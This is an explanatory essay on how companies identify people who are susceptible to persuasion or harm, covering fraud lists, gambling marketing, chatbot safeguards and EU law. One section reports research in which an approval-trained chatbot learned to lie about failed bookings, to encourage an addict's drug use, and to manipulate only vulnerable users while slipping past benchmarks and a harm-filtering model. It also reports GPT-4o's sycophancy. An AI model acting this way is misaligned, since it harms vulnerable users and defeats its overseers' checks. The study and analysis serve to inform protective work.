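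Staff emails show that employees understood their clients' business. After a federal court ordered the psychic scheme to stop in November 2014, a manager wrote to colleagues that "the law caught up with them". An employee later offered another prospective client a model built on the scheme's list of victims. In 2017 the unit took on a sweepstakes client that had registered its name less than 60 days earlier but claimed 178,000 customers. An employee who noticed these warning signs told a colleague to limit how much the client could owe, in case it was shut down. The unit sold the client 5,000 names and later supplied 24,000 more.

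In its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the US Department of Justice, Epsilon admitted that the allegations were true and agreed to pay $127.5 million to victims and a $22.5 million penalty. The prosecution would end if the company kept to the agreement's terms. Epsilon had already closed the unit, which brought in about 1% of its revenue, and parted with the employees it knew to be involved. Another company, KBM Group, admitted similar sales that year, and the department's *Consumer Data Victim Compensation* puts the two companies' payments at a total of $191 million.

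In 2024, a jury convicted two former Epsilon employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, of conspiracy and fraud. Reger received ten years in prison and Lytle four, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Boulder man sentenced to 10 years in prison for mail fraud* (2024).

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted*, the compensation scheme had by then returned $122 million to more than 200,000 victims, or about $600 each. Those victims were roughly 0.7% of the people whose data Epsilon sold to the frauds. The true number of victims is probably higher, because the scheme paid only people with established losses. Still, most people on the lists seem not to have lost money, so a list can be very profitable for a fraudster even if it is wrong about most of the people on it.

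### Facebook and teenagers' moods

In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page document that Facebook executives had prepared for a large bank. The document described how Facebook could use posts, photos and other activity to work out when young people, some only 14, felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure". The analysis covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand.

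Facebook replied that the article was misleading and that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It described the work as one researcher's analysis of anonymous, aggregated data, intended to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It said nobody had used the analysis to target adverts, but admitted that the research had bypassed the company's review process.

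The denial may be accurate, but the information in the document could still be used to harm people. The document reportedly described how young people's moods changed over the week, with many needing confidence in the first few days and wanting to show off achievements at the weekend. An advertiser who knew this could time a campaign for the days when teenagers felt worst, without any tool for identifying individuals.

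Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, disputed the denial when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. In her account, a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an advert for a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's owner, said her testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

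The leaked document is good evidence that Facebook staff saw commercial value in knowing when teenagers felt bad, but only a randomised trial could show whether adverts worked better at those moments. Even if they worked no better, they might do more harm. A girl who already feels ugly may buy nothing after seeing an advert for make-up and still feel worse.

### A gambler rated as high-value

RTM, whose name the English courts have kept private, opened an account with Sky Betting and Gaming in April 2017. The company began sending him marketing in late July. In August 2018 alone, it selected him for 114 email campaigns, according to the High Court judgment quoted in Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler*. He later told the court that he had run out of money, was servicing loans, and had begun to contemplate suicide.

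Sky Betting held around 500 constantly updated data points on each customer, as Computer Weekly's *High Court* reported. Its marketing team used models to predict customers' behaviour and tracked how they responded to its campaigns. The models labelled one customer, RTM, "high value". The company also had a system for stopping marketing to customers at high risk of harm, but its financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to set off, even when he was gambling all the money he could get.

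A marketing model can therefore rate someone as a valuable customer because of the same heavy gambling that a safety team would treat as a warning sign. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk. A model that predicts who will bet more after an offer may rank compulsive gamblers near the top even if it has no information about addiction, because compulsion is one reason people respond to offers.

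In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. Mrs Justice Collins Rice found that he had clicked through consent requests without thinking, and that his gambling had impaired his ability to choose freely. She concluded that he had not validly consented, so Sky Betting had used his data unlawfully. The company replied that it fundamentally disagreed and had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) notes that the judge confined her decision to this case and the period in question.

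The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), on all five of the company's grounds. The court held that consent depends on what a person communicates, for example by ticking a box, and on whether the circumstances made that choice free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company does not have to prove what was in the person's mind, and a person's impaired ability to decide is irrelevant to whether they consented.

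The court also found that Sky Betting had built its customer profiles mainly from transactions. It found no evidence for the widely reported claim that the company had used cookies, the small files that track people's browsing, to personalise the emails RTM complained about. This is little reassurance to other gamblers, because a betting company has to record transactions to operate and so holds this information about every customer.

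How much the company knew about RTM's gambling problem remains unsettled. It conceded that its business interests could not justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler, but the High Court made no finding that it had such grounds. The UK's data regulator reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 over its use of advertising cookies in 2023, but found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. However, none of the five grounds of appeal disputed that the models had rated RTM as high-value.

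The case is ongoing. No court has decided RTM's claim that the company also used his data unfairly, and the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that he received permission in September 2026 for a further appeal on some points.

The courts have not decided how much money the marketing cost him either. He says it made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. Even a randomised trial of the emails would have shown only their average effect on people like him.

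### Targeting that nobody asked for

Sky Betting's staff chose to build models that predicted how customers would behave. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a chatbot can learn to target people without any such model. They studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to win its users' approval, such as a click on a "thumbs up" button.

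The researchers used a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play its users. The simulated users wanted emotional support, help with bookings, advice on a decision or answers to political questions, and the system estimated how they would rate each reply. They then trained the chatbot towards the kinds of conversation that got high ratings and away from those that got low ones. The chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. It also learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement, in one case telling a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week of work.

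The researchers then made most users resistant, so that they rated manipulative replies poorly. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows how training can reward manipulation even when only a small minority of users are vulnerable to it. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. All users approve of 60% of honest replies, but vulnerable users approve of 90% of manipulative replies and other users approve of 10%. Manipulating everyone would cut the approval rate to 11.6%, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise the rate to 60.6%. The overall gain is tiny, but training would reward manipulation in conversations that show signs of vulnerability, because it raises approval there by 30 points.

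The chatbot has then learned how much better manipulation works than honesty on people who write in a certain way, which is very like a CATE. Nobody asked for this estimate, and it isn't stored anywhere as a score. If an auditor asked the developer for its list of persuadable users, the developer could truthfully say it had none.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding this behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and the manipulative chatbots scored little or no worse than the original. Reading a random sample of conversations might not help much either. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 conversations will include two with vulnerable users on average, and has a 13% chance of including none. A reviewer could easily dismiss two bad replies as isolated mistakes. A better test would compare how the chatbot answers the same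 request from users who do and don't show signs of vulnerability.

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by adding safety examples to training and by having another language model reject harmful replies. These measures worked in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the second model didn't catch.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real users. The simulated users were consistent, and the chatbot could identify the vulnerable ones from what they wrote, but real people may give fainter clues or hide their problems. Moore and colleagues found that simulated people can be much easier to sway than real ones. Most real users never rate a reply, and companies usually combine ratings with other training signals. But a company with millions of users has far more data from which a model could learn faint clues. The experiment is strong evidence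 that training on approval can produce targeting, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

A real chatbot later went wrong for a related reason. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

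GPT-4o flattered users so widely that many complained publicly, which helped OpenAI catch the problem quickly. There is no sign that it flattered only vulnerable users. If it had flattered only 2% of users, and they had liked it, far fewer people would have complained.

### When a list is worth having

Lists of susceptible people are more useful to fraudsters when each attempt takes more time or money. A scammer who emails everyone doesn't need a list, because the victims identify themselves by replying. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, analyses this kind of scam. Sending an email takes almost no effort, but the scammer may then spend days corresponding with someone who backs out. An absurd opening story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so the few who reply are the most likely to pay.

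In a simplified version of Herley's model, approaching a person is profitable only if the chance that they will pay, multiplied by the amount, exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose that one person in a thousand would pay $2,000, and that a list contains half of these people and 1% of everyone else. In a population of a million, the list has 10,490 names, including 500 potential victims. The table shows the scammer's profit:

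| Cost per attempt | Approaching everyone | Approaching only the list | What the list adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$18.0 million | $0.79 million | $0.79 million |
| $2 | $0 | $0.98 million | $0.98 million |
| 10 cents | $1.90 million | $1.00 million | Nothing |

At $20 an attempt, the fraud is profitable only with the list. At 10 cents, the scammer earns more by approaching everyone, because keeping to the list would miss 500 people who would have paid. The list is worth most when approaching everyone would just break even. It loses value if costs rise well beyond that point, and above about $95 an attempt even the people on it are not worth approaching. In the marketing example, uplift targeting also gained most when the average message roughly paid for itself.

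Epsilon's clients had to print and post every letter, which helps explain why they paid for names. A human caller costs much more than a letter, but an AI system that can hold the same conversation costs much less than a human caller. If the conversation were a scammer's only cost, cheap AI would make lists of vulnerable people less valuable. Most people would be worse off, because scammers who used to ignore anyone unlikely to pay could afford to try everybody.

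But AI does not remove all of a scammer's costs. People who aren't fooled may report the attempt, and a phone company may then block the number or a bank may close the account that receives the money. If these losses averaged $1.90 per attempt, the cost would rise from 10 cents to $2, and the list would again be worth almost $1 million. Reporting scams and closing accounts quickly therefore protects many people whom scammers would otherwise approach, but it also gives scammers a reason to concentrate on people who are likely to pay and unlikely to complain. Herley also noted that people who waste scammers' time make the business less profitable.

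AI can also make the lists cheaper to compile. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email, which tries to trick the reader into clicking a link. For one group, language models searched for public information about each person and wrote a personalised email without human help. About 54% of that group clicked, the same share as in the group that got emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The experiment did not measure losses or test whether the models could choose the most susceptible people. But if a scammer can research each target for a few cents, even a small improvement in choosing targets would cover the cost.

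These savings matter little to a company whose assistant already talks with millions of people. The company doesn't need to buy a list or decide whom to approach, because vulnerable users are already among them. If training rewards the assistant for winning approval or sales, it can learn to treat those users differently at almost no extra cost to the company, as the chatbot in Williams and Carroll's experiment did.

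## Using the estimates to protect people

A company that can recognise vulnerable users can protect them by warning them, slowing down a risky transaction, no longer showing them adverts, or putting them in touch with someone who can help. To choose whom to protect, it needs to know who is likely to come to harm and whom the safeguard would help, and a persuadability score doesn't measure either of these.

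### Choosing whom to protect

Suppose a bank's staff can phone some customers before their payments go through. The bank looks at three kinds of payment, with 10,000 of each:

| Kind of payment | Scams without calls | Scams with calls | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat payment to a new payee | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| First payment to a new payee | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Payment to a long-standing payee | 10 | 8 | 2 |

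Repeat payments to a new payee carry the most risk, but by then many victims trust the scammer, who may have told them to ignore the bank. If staff have time for only one group, they'll stop five times as many scams by phoning people who are paying someone for the first time. Similarly, the financial aid reminders did little for the students least likely to apply.

Which group benefits more from the calls can depend on whether the bank counts scams or money. If the average scam costs £20,000 among repeat payments and £1,000 among first payments, the calls save £400,000 on repeat payments and £100,000 on first payments. The bank should therefore measure the harm from scams as well as their number.

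The last column of the table is the treatment effect of the safeguard, rather than of the scam. To estimate it, the bank needs a randomised trial of the phone calls. If the bank has more risky payments than its staff can check, it can choose at random which customers to phone without helping fewer people overall. It can't ethically run the trial needed for a persuadability score, because it would have to send scams to its own customers.

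Jakob Jonsson and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with Norway's state gambling company and published it in 2019. They randomly assigned about 3,000 of the company's biggest spenders to a phone call about their spending, a letter about it, or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses, calculated from the bets people placed, fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the no-contact group.

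The Norwegian company found these customers from their spending alone. But a loss that one customer can easily afford may ruin another, and Sky Betting's financial triggers missed RTM for that reason. A lower trigger might have flagged him, but also many people who were in no trouble. A trigger that allowed for income would work better, but the company would have to collect financial information about its customers.

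### Predicting who is under 18

AI companies use age as a rough guide to vulnerability. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day the user is active. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the protections for teenagers.

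Since August 2026, those protections have been part of a version called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists reminders to take a break, limits on harmful content, and alerts to parents who linked their accounts to their child's. OpenAI also shows no adverts to users it places in this version, according to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

The news site The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would leave around 12 million without the protections.

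In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, outside testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and found further gaps. Accounts they had registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The age model relies partly on behaviour, and the testers' habits may have resembled an adult's, but an explicit statement of age should have been enough to trigger the switch.

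The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Waiting for a pattern would reduce false alarms, since a single message may be a joke or a quotation. But it would miss a teenager whose first conversation with the chatbot comes during a crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute has pointed out that parents may feel falsely secure if they don't know how often alerts fail.

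Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, does not allow minors to use it. Its classifiers flag users who mention being under 18, and Anthropic closes the account if a review confirms that they are. Europa Press' *Claude exigirá la identificación a los usuarios con cuentas sospechosas* (2026) reports that the company will also ask users for identification if their accounts look suspicious or seem to belong to minors.

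### Detecting distress and emotional reliance

Age at least has a correct answer, which an identity document can settle. Distress is harder to define and to check. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how many users show signs of it in a given week. The last column applies them to a billion weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had by September 2026, and assumes that the rates haven't changed:

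| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Users per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably.

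In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted conversations rather than people, and about one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. According to The Decoder, the study found emotional attachment in one in 1,200 conversations and dependence on the AI in one in 2,500.

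The ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many severe cases the model missed. The scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a model that rated every severe case as moderate could still reach 95%.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. These conversations were more common when users seemed more vulnerable, and they more often contained signs that such harm had occurred. This makes vulnerability a plausible sign of risk. However, one model rated both vulnerability and harm from the same text, and people in distress may talk more about relationships and health, where these problems are most common anyway. The finding also doesn't show which safeguard would help.

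Users gave these risky conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company therefore can't rely on approval ratings to tell it whom to protect.

A company that detects distress still has to respond well. When a classifier on Claude's website finds signs of suicidal thoughts, a banner offers helplines and a chat with a trained professional. In tests that Anthropic published in late 2025, three of its models responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, one of them did so in only 86% of cases and another in only 78%. These figures don't measure how well the classifier finds people at risk.

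Good results for one model may not carry over to the next. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were worse in some ways than earlier models at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions it gives the models on its website.

ChatGPT's results for teenagers are more worrying. After the launch of the teen version, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the chatbot failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have.

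### Looking for something rare

Even an accurate test mostly finds the wrong people if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of a million users are highly vulnerable. A test has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80% of the vulnerable users, and 95% specificity, so it correctly leaves 95% of the others alone:

| | Highly vulnerable | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 49,500 | 57,500 |
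| Not flagged | 2,000 | 940,500 | 942,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flagged users, or 14%, are highly vulnerable. This share is the test's precision. If p is the share of users who are vulnerable, then

precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

At 0.15%, OpenAI's rate for signs of suicidal planning, the same test would have a precision of 2.3%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, and it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the conversations that matter.

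At the same error rates, a much smaller share of the people flagged are flagged by mistake when the group is larger. Minors make up roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's users, and the model reportedly recognises about 88% of them. If it also misclassified 5% of adults, a figure chosen for illustration, about two-thirds of the people in the teen version would be minors.

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If the company tested the 57,500 flagged users again, and the second test was equally accurate but made unrelated mistakes, 8,875 people would remain on the list and 72% of them would be highly vulnerable. But the two tests together would miss 3,600 vulnerable people, compared with 2,000 for the first test alone. Two language models that read the same conversation will tend to make the same mistakes, so asking the person a question is more likely to add new information than running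 a second model.

False alarms also add up when a test is run often. Suppose a classifier checks every conversation and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If the errors are independent, someone who has 100 conversations a year has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm that year. A company that permanently labelled users after a single alarm would soon have labelled a large share of its regular users.

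### What false alarms cost

Whether 14% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the people on the list. Let B be the average benefit of the safeguard to a vulnerable person and C its average cost to someone flagged by mistake. The safeguard does more good than harm if

precision × B > (1 − precision) × C.

When 14% of flags are correct, about six people are flagged by mistake for each one flagged correctly, so an intervention has to help each correctly flagged person more than six times as much as it harms each person flagged by mistake. A banner with a helpline number easily meets that standard, because anyone who doesn't need it can ignore it. Closing 57,500 accounts to protect 8,000 people would be much harder to justify.

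Holding a payment falls somewhere in between. Since October 2024, British banks that suspect fraud have been able to hold payments for up to 72 hours longer. A hold may protect a customer's life savings, but it could also make someone lose a house they were about to buy. A phone call that resolves the doubt in ten minutes greatly reduces that risk.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the age-prediction system mistakenly put in the teen version of ChatGPT, and who had to give more personal details to get out. A verification company called Persona may ask them for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI doesn't receive the selfie or the ID, and Persona deletes them within seven days. Anyone unwilling to share them can keep using ChatGPT with the teen restrictions.

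Losing access can also hurt people whom the test classified correctly. A vulnerable adult may have good reasons to take a risk, and a bank that overrides her decision treats her as less capable than other customers. If she learns that the bank has labelled her vulnerable, she may feel ashamed and hide her next problem from it. A false alert to a parent could reveal a teenager's private conversation without protecting the teenager. People who expect such an alert may stop telling the chatbot how they feel, and the classifier will then miss them.

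A safeguard can also block useful information. Someone who asks about suicide may be a researcher, a novelist or a worried friend. Anthropic found that its late-2025 models refused no more than 0.075% of harmless requests in this area, so a model can respond carefully without refusing everyone who mentions the subject. Models can also make mistakes other than being too cautious. When Common Sense Media tested Claude, it found that the model provided good crisis resources but often misjudged whether to inform people, listen to them or refer them to someone else.

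### Protection that needs no list

A company can avoid these mistakes by protecting everyone. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that a language model can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise only one side of an issue. The study had 3,208 American participants, including a control group that got no warning. Everyone then talked with a model that tried to change their view.

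In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 60%. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

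The warning may have weakened persuasion by more than 48%. The model nearly always argued against a person's first answer, so some of the change in both groups was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. For example, if people moved 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, but 2 points of each were regression to the mean, the warning would have cut persuasion from 6 points to 2, which is two-thirds rather than half. But people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that an AI changed their mind, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

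The bookshop trial suggests that a warning may work less well in other settings. People know less about an unfamiliar novel than about politics, so participants may have had little to rely on except the chatbot's advice. Orchinik and Rand showed their warning just before a single conversation, but people who see the same text every day may stop reading it.

It is also unclear whether the warning makes people resist good advice. It didn't significantly reduce their general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). But both experiments were about contested political questions, and neither tested whether a warned person would be less willing to accept accurate information about a vaccine.

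A longer lesson did reduce some useful persuasion in a study by Fan and colleagues. Some participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward. Other participants watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a good reason, or recommended hotels.

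The lesson lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%. If this applied equally to the unexplained request for money, the share who agreed to pay would fall from 32% to about 22%. The result is fragile because the confidence interval ran from a 1% to a 66% reduction. Success rates fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, but the trial was too small to measure the effect in each one reliably.

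People who took the lesson showed some signs of having become more discerning. Among those who agreed to pay, the lesson group gave more to charity than the video group ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no good reason ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, though, and the lesson may have changed who refused.

Companies can also make a model less agreeable toward all users. Anthropic gave three models old conversations in which an earlier model might have flattered the user, and checked whether they would change course. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive. The extra disagreement affects every user, including those who were right.

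### When to protect everyone

A general safeguard works best when the harm is spread widely. Suppose the million users in the earlier example include 10,000 highly vulnerable people, each with a 10% risk of harm. The company can show everyone a warning that halves the risk, or give the 57,500 flagged users a stronger safeguard that cuts it by 90%. The better choice depends on the risk to everyone else:

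| Risk to other users | People harmed with no safeguard | Harm prevented by warning everyone | Harm prevented by the targeted safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,950 | 2,975 | 943 |
| 0.01% | 1,099 | 550 | 724 |

In the first row, most of the people harmed are not highly vulnerable, because less vulnerable users far outnumber highly vulnerable ones. Even a perfect list of vulnerable users would leave out 4,950 of the 5,950 people harmed. In the second row, most of the harm falls on the vulnerable group, and the targeted safeguard prevents more harm despite the test's errors.

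The example assumes the warning works equally well for everyone. Orchinik and Rand measured changes in opinion, not harm, and someone who depends on a chatbot emotionally may ignore a warning that works on others. If the warning did nothing for the highly vulnerable, it would prevent only about 50 cases of harm in the second row.

A short warning takes each person a few seconds, but a 15-minute lesson for a million people would take 250,000 hours of their time. A company can't give everyone a call from a counsellor, so it has to choose who gets one, though it can still warn everyone else. It should test whether the call helps the people it chooses, as the Norwegian gambling trial did.

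Many targeted safeguards don't need a permanent list either. A chatbot can show a helpline number when someone mentions suicide, and a bank can question an unusual payment, without keeping a record that the person is vulnerable. A lasting record is more useful when the danger appears only over weeks, as with growing dependence on a chatbot or mounting gambling losses. The company then has to weigh the benefit of an earlier warning against the risk that someone will use the record to find people to exploit.

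## What the law forbids and what it demands

EU law limits the personal data that companies can use to produce persuadability scores and forbids some uses of the scores, but it does not ban the scores themselves. China's rules on AI companions and Britain's rules on online gambling require companies to identify users who are at risk. One rule may therefore require a company to gather information that another rule forbids it to exploit.

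### The AI Act's two bans on harmful influence

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of harmful influence since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaches either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

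The first ban applies only if the technique causes people to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". Persuadability also depends on comparing what people do with what they would have done otherwise. But changing a decision isn't enough to break the law. The technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed one. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* contrast such techniques with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge it. The login message is legal even though it changes what many people in group A do.

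Article 5(1)(b) has no such requirement. In the Commission's view, children and other vulnerable people already have less capacity to make informed decisions.

An authority needs enough evidence that the system is likely to change people's decisions, but it doesn't have to show that any particular person's decision changed because of the system, which nobody can observe. A company's own trial could provide some of that evidence, since a clear effect among high scorers shows that the message changes what some of them do. The trial would not show that the technique was manipulative or that the harm was significant.

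The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company that tested a manipulative chatbot on its customers to learn which of them respond could not rely on the exemption.

### Who counts as vulnerable, and what counts as harm

The list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) is short. The European Commission reads "social or economic situation" as membership of a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty or an ethnic minority. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it, but a system that manipulates lonely people may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). A compulsive gambler might qualify through disability or debt, but neither is certain.

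The AI Act does not define significant harm. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It adds that the effect on each individual must be significant, so small losses to many people don't qualify, even if the total is large. If a manipulative sales pitch cost a million people £5 each, the Act would probably not apply, despite the total loss of £5 million. Consumer law might, because it doesn't require significant harm.

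Authorities normally assess a technique by its likely effect on an average member of the group it targets. This approach could miss a chatbot like the one in Williams and Carroll's experiment, which manipulated only a small minority. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised or harms a vulnerable minority.

The guidelines are not binding, and courts may interpret the Act differently. The Commission advises reading the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

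### Profiling, adverts and elections

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers making a persuadability score for a named person, even if no one uses it. The regulation counts this as profiling because it involves automatically using personal data to predict someone's behaviour. A company needs a legal basis for profiling, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests. Anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company then has to stop.

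Stricter rules protect "special categories" of data, including health, ethnic origin and political opinions. A company generally needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to use them. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can belong to these categories even if they reveal such facts only indirectly. A model could therefore break the rules without a column labelled "health" if its other features reveal who is ill.

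The Court of Appeal's ruling against RTM, made under the UK's version of these rules, showed that consent is a weak safeguard for the people most at risk.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans two kinds of targeted advertising on online platforms, even when the user consents. Platforms may not show adverts based on profiling with special categories of data, or show any profiling-based adverts to people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank with corporate members, notes that the ban on using sensitive data applies whatever legal basis the company claims. A platform that targeted 14-year-olds who felt worthless would clearly break the second rule. If it targeted adults who felt the same, whether it broke the first rule would depend on whether the data revealed a health condition, since sadness alone is not a special category.

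Political advertising has its own EU law, Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025. It allows targeted political adverts online only if the personal data used came from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to this use. It bans altogether both profiling with special categories of personal data and targeting people more than a year below voting age. Targeted adverts must also state that they are targeted and give the main criteria used.

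These rules would prohibit many of the scores that American campaigns use. A campaign in the EU could not use estimated party support or race to choose who sees an online advert. It could still test several adverts on volunteers and show the best one to everybody.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some breaches that affect several countries.

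EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the draft would extend the DSA's two advertising limits from online platforms to all traders. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 leaves out a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment.

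Neither article would oblige a trader to process more personal data to work out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, since a duty to check would mean profiling everyone. But a trader that never checks will seldom reach "reasonable certainty", so it may keep charging vulnerable people more. A trader that runs a good detection system to protect its customers would take on legal duties that a less careful competitor avoids.

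The draft would also change the general test of vulnerability. Current law refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new wording adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That would cover a recent bereavement, but perhaps not an evening of loneliness. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, money worries and loneliness all change how people respond to sales pressure, and that companies can observe these states and adapt to them.

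Others disagree about whether to write vulnerability into the law. In May 2026 the DSA Observatory, a research project, proposed stating explicitly that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches a trader's duty of care. CIPL argued that protecting people by category of vulnerability would duplicate the GDPR and the DSA and create legal uncertainty. CIPL is right that the laws overlap on health data and minors, but they overlap much less on an adult's mood or debts, which leaves a gap.

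For addictive features, such as endless scrolling and some interactions with AI, the draft mainly requires a way to turn them off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone, which would have protected vulnerable people without identifying them. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this partly because it would disrupt companies' business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features.

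### Laws that require companies to look

China takes the opposite approach for AI companions. A draft of its rules asked providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that providers must detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis. They must also remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and show a pop-up message to anyone who seems dependent. To comply, providers have to monitor every conversation for signs of vulnerability.

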